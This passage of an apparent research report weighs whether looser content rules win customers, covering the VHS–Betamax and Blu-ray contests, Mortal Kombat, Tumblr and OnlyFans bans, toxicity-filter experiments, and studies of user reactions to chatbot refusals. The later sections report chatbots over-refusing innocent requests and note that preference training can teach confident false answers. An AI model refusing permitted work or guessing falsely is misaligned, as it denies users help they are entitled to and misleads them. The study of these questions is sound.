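Even if such a count showed fewer titles on Beta, Sony's attitude to pornography would be only one possible reason. Matsushita, which held a controlling stake in JVC, developed equipment for copying VHS tapes at high speed and quickly supplied cheap recorders to duplication firms. Cusumano and colleagues found that Sony was less effective at supplying such equipment for Beta. Magnetic Video, the first company to offer feature films on cassette, expanded its plant until it could make 2.4 VHS tapes for every Beta tape. Adult studios would have had the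 same reasons to favour VHS as other studios.

If adult studios did prefer VHS, they may have been reacting to its longer playing time rather than to a content rule. The original Betamax cassette held one hour, which was too short for most feature films, pornographic or not. Bakker and Taalas say that film producers preferred VHS for this reason, and they mention Sony's supposed policy separately.

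### When did VHS take the lead?

Cusumano and colleagues compiled production figures for the two formats, which show how early the market turned.

| Year | Beta recorders made (thousands) | VHS recorders made (thousands) | Beta's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 28% |
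| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |

Beta accounted for 58% of machines made from 1975 to 1977, but fell behind in 1978 and never recovered. Its sales still grew until 1984 because the whole market was growing even faster. The Los Angeles Times reported that Beta's market share fell from 41% in 1980 to a little more than 15% in 1984. That is a steeper fall than the table shows, perhaps because the newspaper counted only American sales.

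Adult films alone probably do not explain why VHS overtook Beta, though the dates allow it. Adult tapes reached American shops in 1977, and VHS took the lead the next year. Beta's share fell from 56% to 40% in 1978, so adult films would have had to sway 16 of every 100 buyers. Only about 25 of every 100 American owners bought any prerecorded tapes in those years, so nearly two-thirds of those who did would have had to choose VHS because of adult films, which were also available on Beta. That proportion is implausibly high, although the calculation is rough because it compares an American survey with worldwide production.

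Prerecorded tapes became important later in the contest. Cusumano and colleagues describe a bandwagon in the 1980s, when American sales and rentals of recorded tapes doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and the larger choice led more people to buy VHS. By then, adult films were about a seventh of sales and perhaps a quarter of rentals, so most of the tapes attracting people to VHS were not adult films.

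The popular story is hard to reconcile with this timing. Adult films may have dominated recorded tapes in the late 1970s, but few buyers cared about recorded tapes then. By the mid-1980s, when recorded tapes mattered a great deal, adult films no longer dominated them and VHS had been ahead for years. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run even without the rental boom, which mainly hastened Beta's end and kept it from surviving as a second format.

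### What else favoured VHS?

The most obvious difference between the formats was recording time. RCA, then a leading American television manufacturer, tested 200 of its own recorders with American customers in early 1974 and concluded that a machine needed to play for at least two hours to succeed. It rejected Betamax that autumn because Sony's machine recorded for only one hour. JVC's first VHS machine, introduced in October 1976, recorded for two.

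Sony caught up five months later, so the one-hour limit cannot be the whole explanation. But RCA then asked Matsushita for a machine that "could record a football game", which meant at least three hours. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled the recording time to four hours within two months. According to Cusumano and colleagues, Matsushita's four-hour machine went on sale in October 1977, while Sony had nothing comparable until March 1979. Beta's disadvantage in recording time was therefore greatest in 1978, the year it lost the lead.

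**Alliances between manufacturers** had begun to favour VHS before most people had seen a video recorder. Sony wanted other companies to adopt Betamax but did not want to make machines for them to sell under their own names. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused, saying that the machine was not yet ready. It seems to have hoped for a deal with Matsushita instead. JVC supplied finished VHS machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and let its partners help develop the format. Akio Morita, Sony's president at the time, later admitted that the company should have worked harder to recruit supporters.

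These decisions mattered because people bought recorders from the companies that already sold them televisions. In 1976, the companies that would later support VHS sold nearly 60% of the colour televisions in Japan, compared with 37% for the Beta group. In the United States, the VHS group sold 49% and the Beta group 41%. JVC also recruited most of the European brands that were not committed to a third format from Philips.

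RCA was the most important company to win over. JVC was too small to supply it, but Matsushita agreed in March 1977 to deliver about 50,000 four-hour machines by the end of the year. General Electric, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes then joined the VHS group, reasoning that whatever RCA supported would probably become the American standard. By 1978, VHS manufacturers could make 126,000 machines a month and Beta manufacturers 65,000.

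Price is a less clear-cut explanation. Hall argues that competition among the many VHS manufacturers made their machines cheaper than Sony's. Cusumano and colleagues compared models introduced over ten years and found that neither format had more than a temporary advantage in price, features or picture quality. But a temporary advantage could matter if it came at the right moment. In August 1977, RCA announced prices below Sony's. Zenith was paying Sony $100 more for each Beta machine than RCA was paying Matsushita for each VHS machine. Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match RCA's prices.

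None of these explanations involves pornography. Cusumano and colleagues conclude that JVC's alliances and Matsushita's investment were decisive. They relied on company interviews, trade reports and production data and did not measure how much each cause contributed, so they could be wrong about the relative weights. But unlike the pornography story, their account identifies companies that chose VHS, often explains why, and dates most of those choices to before or during the first year adult tapes were on sale.

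### Could Sony still have won?

*The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986* (Ohashi, 2003) estimated how much each format's popularity made it more popular, and found significant indirect network effects. It also estimated that Beta would probably have dominated the market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its machines more aggressively at the start.

If that estimate is right, Sony could have won by getting more recorders into homes before VHS was established, without changing its attitude to pornography.

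Park (2004), in *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies*, studied American sales from 1981 to 1988. Depending on the year, the network advantage of VHS explained at least 70% to 87% of the logarithm of the ratio between VHS and Beta sales. For example, if VHS outsold Beta by four to one, as it did worldwide in 1984, and the network advantage explained 70% of the logarithm of that ratio, the remaining differences between the formats would give VHS a lead of only about 1.5 to one. At 87%, that lead would be about 1.2 to one.

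Park found that most of this advantage in the early 1980s came from the expectation that VHS would grow faster than Beta. People were choosing the format they thought would have more users and more tapes in the future. These estimates explain how VHS extended its lead but not what created it, because Park's data begin three years after VHS moved ahead.

Some writers had used VHS as an example of lock-in, in which an early accident commits a market to the worse product. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that VHS was the better product for most buyers because it recorded for longer. Beta also had the early lead and lost it, which is evidence against the idea that small early leads decide such contests.

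The technical comparison mostly supports them. Hall gives Betamax, which has a reputation for better pictures, 250 lines of horizontal detail against 240 for VHS. That difference disappeared when Sony slowed the tape to record for two hours. Few buyers would have chosen ten extra lines over being able to record a whole film or football match.

The economic historian Paul David, whose account of the QWERTY keyboard had helped start the wider dispute, replied to such criticism that history can determine which product wins even when the winner is not inferior. Ohashi's result fits that view because it suggests that Sony could have changed the outcome through its early decisions. Park's *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (2004) partly supports both sides. In its simulations, the market's move to VHS never became irreversible, but Sony would have needed an advantage large enough to offset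 the number of VHS machines already in use and the expectation that VHS would keep growing. Sony's actual efforts only interrupted Betamax's decline for a while.

The video contest gives little support for the idea that network effects can turn any small lead into a permanent one. Sony had the lead, a famous brand and a machine on sale more than a year before its rival, but lost to competitors that offered longer recordings and had more companies selling their machines. This weakens the case that a looser content rule could be very valuable to a company even if it attracted only a few customers.

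### Blu-ray against HD DVD

A second format war, in the mid-2000s, was a chance to test the idea that pornography decides the winner. Sony and its partners promoted Blu-ray as the high-definition successor to the DVD, while Toshiba and its partners promoted HD DVD. Commentators recalled Betamax and asked which format the adult studios would choose.

Sources disagree about whether the adult industry preferred HD DVD or Blu-ray. Digital Trends says that adult producers preferred HD DVD and that many people therefore expected it to win. Bakker and Taalas, writing during the contest, say that big companies preferred Blu-ray for its extra possibilities, but the works they cite for this date from 1996 and 2000, before Blu-ray existed, so their claim deserves little weight. In the 2006 *Macworld* interview that Hall found, Ron Wagner of the television company E! Entertainment said that Betamax failed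 because the adult industry supported VHS, and that E! was backing Blu-ray for the same reason.

Sony's position seems to have changed little. Hall reports that Sony's Blu-ray plants do not copy pornography, but independent plants do, so adult films can appear on Blu-ray without Sony's help.

Blu-ray beat HD DVD. Every PlayStation 3 games console contained a Blu-ray drive, so millions of homes already had a player. Hollywood studios were split between the formats until January 2008, when Warner Bros. announced that it would release its high-definition films only on Blu-ray. Toshiba abandoned HD DVD the following month.

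If adult studios preferred HD DVD, their support was not enough to save it. Sony won that format war even though its own plants refused adult films, which is evidence against the idea that such a refusal is fatal. But this was an easier test for Sony than the one in the 1970s, because by 2008 people could find pornography online and few needed a new disc player to watch it in private. The adult industry might have influenced buyers in 1977 and lost that influence 30 years later.

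Technology analyst Steve Duplessie had doubted all along that the adult industry chose winners. He told Computerwoche that adult companies, like any other business, would supply whatever format their customers wanted. If he was right, adult studios would favour the winning format because it was winning, which would explain why their support can look decisive in hindsight.

### Formats and chatbots

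Two contests are too few to isolate the effect of a content rule when the competitors differed in so many other ways. A fair test would compare two similar products, only one of which allowed adult content. Neither contest provided this comparison, because people could buy adult films for all four formats or have them made by independent firms.

Sony also had less control over how customers used its product than a company that runs its own chatbot. It could refuse to copy an adult film, but it could not stop a Betamax owner from playing one. When a chatbot refuses to write erotica, the user cannot get it from that product. An AI developer's rules therefore affect its customers much more directly than Sony's did, so debunking the Betamax story does not show that those rules have no commercial effect. Open-weight models are a closer comparison, because their developers lose control of how people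 use them once the parameters are public.

Coopersmith's pattern may be more useful than the story about Sony. If it holds, permissiveness toward adult content helps a company most when its product is new, expensive and has few other uses. The benefit shrinks as the product gains other uses. A start-up selling a new kind of companion device might gain more from allowing sexual content than the maker of a general chatbot that people already use for work and study.

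Even then, serving the early customers may bring legal trouble and drive away other customers. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times reported legal action against dealers offering adult tapes in Arizona, Ohio and Washington, and pressure on others from local governments and conservative groups. The Digital Trends article suggests that pay-per-view television may have suffered in the 1990s because people associated it so closely with pornography that mainstream studios looked for other ways to distribute their films. This is one writer's opinion, without sales figures, but a permissive product could plausibly win one group of customers and put off a larger one this way.

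The Betamax story can also influence companies even if it isn't true. Wagner cited it while explaining which disc format a television company would support, and an AI executive could cite it to argue for looser rules.

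## Games and online platforms that changed their content rules

In 1993, the same violent video game went on sale on the same day with blood on one console and without it on another, which allows a more direct comparison than any in the format wars. Tumblr and OnlyFans each announced a ban on adult content on a known date, so each site can be compared before and after its announcement. All three cases mainly concern lawful content that some people find offensive. The best evidence on content that injures people comes from experiments on abusive posts on social media.

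### Mortal Kombat with and without blood

*Mortal Kombat* is a fighting game that Midway released in arcades in 1992. The winner of a fight could finish off the loser with a "fatality", such as tearing out his heart. Acclaim published the home versions on 13 September 1993, the two main ones for rival consoles, the Sega Genesis and the Super Nintendo. Nintendo had built its brand on family entertainment, and according to Forsythe's *How Mortal Kombat's Super Nintendo debut changed video games forever*, it had the blood changed to grey sweat and several fatalities toned down. Sega's version also started without blood, but a simple code restored it, and word of the code soon spread.

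Forsythe writes that the Genesis version outsold the Super Nintendo version five to one, but gives no source. Commonly cited totals are 4.33 million copies for the Genesis and about 6.5 million for all home consoles. If both are right, the other console versions together sold about 2.2 million, so Sega's version outsold Nintendo's by at least two to one. At five to one, Nintendo would have sold fewer than 900,000 copies, which is possible but unproven.

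Jeff Peters, who directed the Nintendo version, said everyone involved believed that the changes required by the content rule had hurt sales: "If you wanted the gore, you bought the Sega version." He added that people who wanted the better-looking and better-playing game bought Nintendo's. Forsythe, however, quotes a magazine preview that rated the Super Nintendo's graphics higher but said the Genesis version had better control as well as blood.

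A console also cost much more than a game, and most people presumably bought the version for the machine they already had, so the sales ratio partly reflects how many homes had each console. A fairer measure would be copies sold per console owner, compared with the same figure for other games released on both machines.

Sega was gaining on Nintendo for other reasons too. Nintendo Life reports that Sega was that autumn outselling Nintendo in shops for the first time, and that each month more publishers were abandoning agreements to make games only for Nintendo.

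Nintendo changed its rule within a year. *Mortal Kombat II* came out in September 1994 with its gore intact on both consoles, and the Super Nintendo box carried a warning for players under 17. According to Inverse, the sequel earned $50 million in its first week.

If the blood had mattered to sales, Nintendo's share should have risen with the sequel, which had blood in both versions. A fan wiki, srk.shib.live, says Nintendo's version did win this time, but gives no figures and also calls that version better in every measurable way. Market research figures collected on Fandom, another fan-written site, put American sales in 1994 at 1.93 million for the two consoles combined. Without separate figures, it is hard to tell whether Nintendo recovered its share, or whether any gain came from the blood or the better game.

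Any advantage Sega gained from the blood lasted about a year before Nintendo copied it. Games could also compete without gore. On the same list, *Donkey Kong Country*, a cartoonish game available only on the Super Nintendo, sold 2.06 million copies in the United States in 1994, more than *Mortal Kombat II* sold on both consoles. *NBA Jam*, a basketball game, outsold both games.

According to Forsythe, game makers also rushed out imitations, including Sega's own *Eternal Champions*, and competed to invent the most gruesome finishing move.

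### The hearings and the rating system

Nintendo gained little politically from its stricter version of *Mortal Kombat*. On 9 December 1993, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herbert Kohl held a hearing on violent video games. According to the edited transcript *The Ratings Game, Part 2* (2021), Lieberman showed clips of the Sega and Nintendo versions and said that Nintendo's, which left out the blood and decapitation, was "still a violent game". Game Developer reports that Nintendo tried to use its stricter version against Sega. Forsythe, citing a book on the period, writes that Sega's representative responded by showing a bazooka-style gun sold for use with Nintendo games.

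Sega introduced its own age ratings shortly before *Mortal Kombat* reached homes. It then agreed to work with Nintendo on a joint system, and most of the industry signed up on the morning of the hearing. The transcript's editor attributes this to fear of government action. Kohl pointed out that Nintendo and Sega together controlled 90% of the market, so the system would work if they made it a priority. Lieberman would have preferred them to remove the worst violence, and worried that companies would use a violent rating as a selling point.

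The video game industry set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board in 1994 (Gaudiosi, 2015, *Do we care about violence in video games?*). Inverse credits the ratings with allowing the gore in *Mortal Kombat II*, since Nintendo could warn parents instead of removing the blood. Political pressure therefore led to common labels and, on Nintendo's console, looser content.

### Tumblr's ban on adult content

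On 3 December 2018, Tumblr, a blogging site then owned by the telecoms company Verizon, announced that it would ban adult content from 17 December. Stampler (2018), in *Tumblr to Ban ‘Adult Content.’ Some Users Aren’t Happy*, reported that Apple had removed Tumblr from its App Store two weeks earlier because some users had posted images of child sexual abuse. Tumblr said it had been considering a ban for some time, but the timing suggests that Apple's decision played a part.

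Tumblr's traffic fell from 521 million visits in December to 370 million in February, according to estimates from the analytics firm SimilarWeb, reported by PinkNews in *Tumblr suffers 150 million drop in traffic after porn ban* (2019) and by others. Total visits fell 29%, but February is three days shorter than December. Visits per day fell about 21%, from 16.8 million to 13.2 million.

December is also a worse baseline than November because the ban was in force for the last two weeks of December. Some users may already have left by then, while others may have visited more often to protest or save their posts.

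IFLScience mentions a study that classed up to 22% of Tumblr's users as consumers of adult content. This is close to the fall in daily visits, but the users who left were not necessarily the ones who viewed adult content. Tumblr's filter also blocked innocent posts. Innovation Village reports that it mistook pictures of dogs, Jesus and superheroes for pornography, so bloggers who had never posted anything explicit had a reason to leave too.

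Many users objected to more than the loss of pornography. In *The demise of #NSFW*, Sybert (2021) examined 238 Tumblr posts about the ban and found people disputing the owners' right to govern the site at all. The filmmaker Courtney Trouble told PinkNews that the ban would take away a vital part of a community for queer and trans people. A site that removes something its users have built their social lives around may lose more users than it would have gained by allowing it from the start. Tumblr's losses are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot would gain by permitting erotica.

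Still, some people probably left because of the rule. Innovation Village reports that some went to Mastodon and Pillowfort, two much less well-known sites. There is little sign that Tumblr's larger competitors loosened their rules to attract them.

The traffic figures end about ten weeks after the ban, too soon to tell whether the losses were permanent, and they do not measure profit. According to Statista, Tumblr defended the ban as a decision that "better positions it for long-term growth among more types of users". An ad-funded site could lose a fifth of its visits and still increase its profit if advertisers paid more for the rest, but Tumblr offered no figures to show that this had happened.

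### OnlyFans and its banks

OnlyFans lets people sell photos and videos to subscribers, and it grew largely through adult performers. On 19 August 2021, it announced that it would ban most sexual content starting on 1 October. At the time, it had more than 1.5 million creators and about ten times as many viewers, according to Fortune (2021).

In a presentation to investors that Axios obtained and Statista summarises, OnlyFans projected that customers' spending would rise from $2.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2022, and that its own net revenue would grow more than fivefold, to $2.5 billion. These forecasts may have been optimistic, since the company made them to raise money. Even so, OnlyFans reportedly struggled to find investors because of its reputation for adult content.

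OnlyFans founder Tim Stokely told the Financial Times that "the short answer is banks" when explaining the ban on explicit sexual content. He named JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Metro Bank. Novara Media's *OnlyFans’ Ban* reports that, in Stokely's account, the banks refused transactions because of "reputational risk". It adds that the ban was due to start two weeks before new terms from Mastercard took effect. *OnlyFans founder blames ‘unfair’ banks for ban on explicit sexual content* (Harris, 2021) reports that Stokely also said he would "absolutely" allow explicit content again if banks relented.

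Banks may not have been the only reason for the ban, since OnlyFans also had a motive to become more respectable to attract new investors. According to Fortune, the company had reportedly told investors in June about plans to grow without nudity, and it had announced a nudity-free version of its service two days before the ban.

On 25 August, after six days of protest from creators and fans, OnlyFans reversed its decision. It thanked people for "making your voices heard" and said it had "secured assurances necessary to support our diverse creator community". The protests showed how much the ban could hurt its business, but the company said it could drop the ban only because its banks would keep processing payments. It is unknown whether the protests influenced the banks. Fortune reported that many sex workers doubted the reversal was sincere.

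OnlyFans's ban never took effect, so nobody can measure how many customers it would have driven away, and competitors had no new rule to copy. But OnlyFans had more to lose than a typical chatbot company would. Its subscribers paid for particular creators, so a performer who moved to another site could take customers along. This indirect network effect made the creators' threat to leave more serious.

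### Experiments that hid toxic posts

Tumblr and OnlyFans changed their rules under pressure from gatekeepers, and the two versions of *Mortal Kombat* differed in other ways besides blood, so these cases don't isolate the effect of content. Experiments can do so by changing what a randomly chosen group of users sees.

For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022 to install a browser extension. The extension recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks without changing anything, then hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them for six weeks without telling them. The researchers defined toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that might make someone leave a discussion. They hid anything that an algorithm predicted three in ten people would call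 toxic, which was 6.6% of what these users would otherwise have seen.

People whose feeds were filtered to remove toxic material spent 9% less time on Facebook and 7% less on YouTube, with no clear change on Twitter. They saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter, although the Twitter result was only marginally significant. They also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media. Engagement fell more among people who had seen more toxic material beforehand.

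This is some of the best evidence that removing unpleasant content can send users to competitors. But the effects were small in absolute terms, at 1.3 minutes a day on Facebook, and the researchers estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 across all users for the six weeks. The overall fall in engagement also became only marginally significant when they used a more cautious calculation that accounted for each person behaving similarly from day to day.

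Two much larger trials found no such loss. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the trials, each with 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The first filter, in 2022, acted only after someone reported a comment, and it reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. The second, launched in November 2023, scored posts as soon as they appeared and cut views of offensive ones by 95%. Neither filter significantly reduced visits, adverts seen or posts written.

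The Nextdoor trials were big enough to detect an effect less than half the size of the one in the browser experiment, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A better explanation is that Nextdoor removed less content. Its second filter hid only posts that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for toxicity, whereas the browser extension hid anything above 0.3. The scores came from different algorithms, but a post evidently had to be much more offensive for Nextdoor to hide it. Nextdoor users also join under their real names and mostly talk to people who live nearby, so they may have come for local news rather than arguments. A platform may lose almost no attention when it removes only its worst posts, and begin to lose more when it removes milder ones.

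What a platform loses by reducing toxicity also depends on how it does so. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment in India that replaced some users' personalised feeds with random posts. For each rupee of advertising lost, the average user saw 2.5 fewer toxic posts, while users who kept their personalised feeds saw 19 a month. But random feeds also remove the jokes and songs that people like, so the drop in toxicity can't account for the whole loss. An eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky used a gentler method, showing fewer toxic posts and giving less prominence to people who post constantly. Northwestern University (2026) reports that users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

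### Attention is not the same as satisfaction

People may look at toxic posts without wanting more of them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, but respondents seemed to want more money to read hateful posts than similar neutral ones. Swearing had no such effect, and respondents found the post with profanity more entertaining than a milder version.

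A user's irritated curiosity is as valuable as pleasure to a site that sells advertising, but it may be worth nothing to a subscription business. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024), a platform funded by subscriptions has no incentive to show harmful content if there are no network effects, because the content makes people less willing to pay. Most chatbot users also choose what to ask for, whereas the people in these experiments were shown toxic posts. The browser extension also hid posts without telling users, while someone whose chatbot refuses a request knows it immediately.

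Abusive posts can also drive away the people they target. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) collected 6,000 tweets that denied the Holocaust or contained slurs (nearly all about disability) and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reported tweets were 66% more likely to disappear within three weeks, although removal remained rare. The users who posted them did not become significantly less active, but the people those users had replied to spent about 10% more time on Twitter, or about 13% more when the tweet was an attack.

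These results are compatible with those of the browser experiment. The extension hid posts from ordinary readers, who may have found them interesting, while Twitter's moderators acted against people who were abusing someone. A platform that hides hostile posts could lose attention from readers but gain it from the people it protects. The browser experiment could hardly measure that gain, because everyone outside it still saw the abuse.

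Users may barely notice changes in moderation. Jiménez-Durán told half of 3,000 Twitter users that the company acted on 3.6% of hateful tweets and the other half that it acted on 9.1%. Both figures were accurate but used different definitions of hate speech. The two groups wanted almost exactly the same payment, about $34, to give up social media for a week. Before learning the figures, the typical user had guessed 36%.

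A dramatic change can still prompt people to look elsewhere. Jiménez-Durán's article for ProMarket (2022) shows that new sign-ups at Gab, a network known for its far-right users, rose sharply when larger companies suspended Donald Trump in January 2021. Late in 2022, people who worried that Elon Musk would relax Twitter's rules moved to Mastodon. Users looked for both looser and stricter alternatives, but sign-ups alone don't show how many stayed.

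Advertisers' reaction to Musk's takeover may also have been temporary. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues note that the price of a thousand advert views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. However, a site can charge more per advert and still earn less if it sells fewer of them.

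## How users respond when a chatbot refuses

Chatbot users see every refusal, whereas Twitter users had little idea how often Twitter acted on hateful posts. A user who is refused may dislike it but carry on (dissatisfaction), abandon the conversation (disengagement) or move to another developer's chatbot (switching). Only switching gives a permissive rival a new customer, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

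Researchers have studied dissatisfaction through ratings and votes, and disengagement through records of real conversations. No one seems to have published figures on how many customers switch developers because of refusals.

### How people rate refusals

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared ways for a chatbot to refuse requests in a study of about 105 people. Participants found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones, and less useful, appropriate and relevant.

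A larger experiment separated the wording of a refusal from the user's reason for asking. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people questions to ask a chatbot, each with a motive to imagine. One question was about common ways to prevent network intrusions, and the motive was either to protect an employer's network or to break into someone else's. Participants then read a prewritten response and rated it from 1 to 7.

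Some responses answered the question fully. Others refused flatly, refused with a reason, or refused but pointed to related information. A fifth type, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, discussed the topic in general terms but left out anything the user could act on. The table gives the average ratings implied by their results.

| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
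|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Partial compliance closed about 60% of the gap in satisfaction between a flat refusal and a full answer. If customers react the same way, a strict developer could avoid much of the irritation that refusals cause by changing how its model declines requests, without giving more help to people who mean harm. This would reduce a permissive rival's advantage.

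However, the experiment may make partial compliance look better than it is. The partially compliant responses appeared cooperative but were deliberately vague, and the participants had no real use for the information. Someone who needed an answer might be more annoyed to discover that the chatbot had withheld it without saying so.

The motive participants imagined made almost no difference to their satisfaction, which is not very surprising because all the questions looked innocent, such as how vaccines work and which classic jokes have stood the test of time. Refusing these questions looks like over-refusal even to someone pretending to have a bad motive, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people react when a chatbot declines a plainly harmful request.

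People can also dislike a refusal without thinking much worse of the chatbot. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans a chatbot's responses to 18 questions. None, two or four of the responses were refusals, depending on the group. Participants rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no significant difference when there were four.

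Participants were more satisfied with answers, even false ones, than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Yet at the end of the session, all the groups gave the chatbot similar overall ratings, which covered trust, usefulness and whether people intended to use it again. The exception was people who particularly dislike uncertainty, who rated the chatbot that never refused about 0.4 points higher.

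Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a flat refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again by three points on a seven-point scale. The timing of the question probably explains much of the difference. Zheng's participants answered it right after a single response, when they knew little else about the chatbot. Nahar and colleagues asked after 18 responses, at least 14 of which were answers, which is closer to a regular customer's experience. But the refusals in Nahar's study said only that the system was unable to answer, and people may resent a refusal more when it implies that they asked for something wrong.

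### Votes between two answers

On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, people see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. This is close to a blind test of whether users want permissiveness. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons.

Pasch classified refusals as ethical if they cited safety, law or propriety (such as declining to explain how to hack a computer), and as technical if the model lacked the ability or information to help (such as declining to give the current gold price without live data). Pasch counted responses that gave both kinds of reason as ethical refusals, and those that raised a concern but still attempted the task as "disclaimers" rather than refusals. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and trained a classifier on most of them. The classifier correctly categorised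 88% of the responses held back for testing.

Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ordinary answers 36%. Ordinary answers won less than half because many comparisons ended in ties. Ethical refusals won 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers. After accounting for the models compared and the length and relevance of their answers, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21.

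Responses with ethical disclaimers won 27% of the time against ordinary answers, much more often than refusals did. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues also found that people minded a cautious attempt to help far less than a refusal.

Both answers in each comparison respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain why refusals lost to ordinary answers. Prompt differences might explain part of the gap between ethical and technical refusals, because the two kinds respond to different questions.

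Pasch also checked whether people accept refusals of more serious requests. OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens for categories such as violence, hate and illegal activity, flagged only 30% of the prompts that had led to ethical refusals. The rest included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. On prompts about illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied on the rest.

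Voters therefore penalised refusals somewhat less when the request was more serious, but still seldom preferred them. Only the people who had made a request voted on its refusal, so the votes do not show that customers in general want a chatbot that helps with crimes. A business customer or a worried parent might vote differently.

Each ethical refusal carries a large penalty, but such refusals made up only 2.7% of all responses in Pasch's data. If avoiding a refusal raises the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, a typical model that stopped refusing on ethical grounds would win about one more comparison in every hundred. A model that refuses much more often than average would gain more.

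*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used votes from the same website to model market shares. In the model, users decide whether to make risky requests and which chatbot is likely to respond best, given the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models refused more but gave better answers and had larger shares. Their strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky requests. If every developer had to follow the same content rules, the proprietary models could gain share.

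This suggests that permissiveness can win a weaker product some business, but not enough to overtake a better one. However, the shares come from a model fitted to votes, and nobody in the data switched subscriptions.

### What developers teach their models to prefer

People's preferences can also make a chatbot more permissive without anyone deciding to loosen its rules. Developers often collect people's judgements of alternative answers and use them to train a **reward model**, a program that predicts which answers people will like. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the people judging resemble Chatbot Arena's voters, this training will usually discourage refusals.

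Similarly, Nahar and colleagues warn that if people prefer a confident false answer to an admission of ignorance, training on their preferences can teach a chatbot to guess.

However, existing reward models do not consistently favor compliance. Zheng and colleagues used five of them, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, to grade responses. Partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people liked most, often ranked last among the refusals. Several graders ranked flat refusals first when the user's stated motive was malicious. But on a set of harmful-looking questions, two of the reward models ranked full answers first regardless of motive.

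In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that AI graders rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did, with no such difference for technical refusals. A developer that relies on AI graders may therefore end up with a stricter chatbot than a developer that relies on users' votes, even if both publish the same rules.

### Do people carry on after a refusal?

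Voting takes a moment and doesn't commit the voter to anything, whereas in an ordinary chat the user sees one response and either replies or leaves. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used records of real conversations to estimate how a refusal affects that choice.

A raw comparison of how often people continue after refusals and after answers can be badly misleading. Models refuse some kinds of request much more often than others, and the people who make those requests may be less likely to continue whatever the response. With Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points, small enough to be due to chance. For GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, one raw comparison suggested that refusals made people slightly more likely to continue,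 while the adjusted estimate suggested they made people less likely to.

Kireyev's method relies on chatbots generating their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In one set of records, a version of GPT-4 received ten identical requests for an episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog, part of a series based on the film *Encanto*. The model refused nine times and complied once. Nothing in the request accounts for the difference, so comparing what users did after a refusal with what they did after compliance is close to a randomised experiment.

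To include prompts that were similar but not identical, Kireyev proceeded in four steps:

1. An AI judge labelled the first response in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Software converted each prompt into 1,024 numbers representing its content, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored its risk. Kireyev kept only prompts with at least a slight risk score, since refusals are concentrated there.
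3. A statistical model predicted how likely each user was to continue if the chatbot answered. In one of the *Encanto* conversations that ended in a refusal, the prediction was 29%. The user left, so this conversation counts as a loss of 29 points.
4. A second statistical model estimated how likely each prompt was to draw a refusal. Kireyev used answered conversations to correct the predictions, giving more weight to those that resembled refused ones. In the *Encanto* conversation where GPT-4 complied, the predicted chance of continuing was 37%, but the user left anyway. This lowers the estimated cost of refusals.

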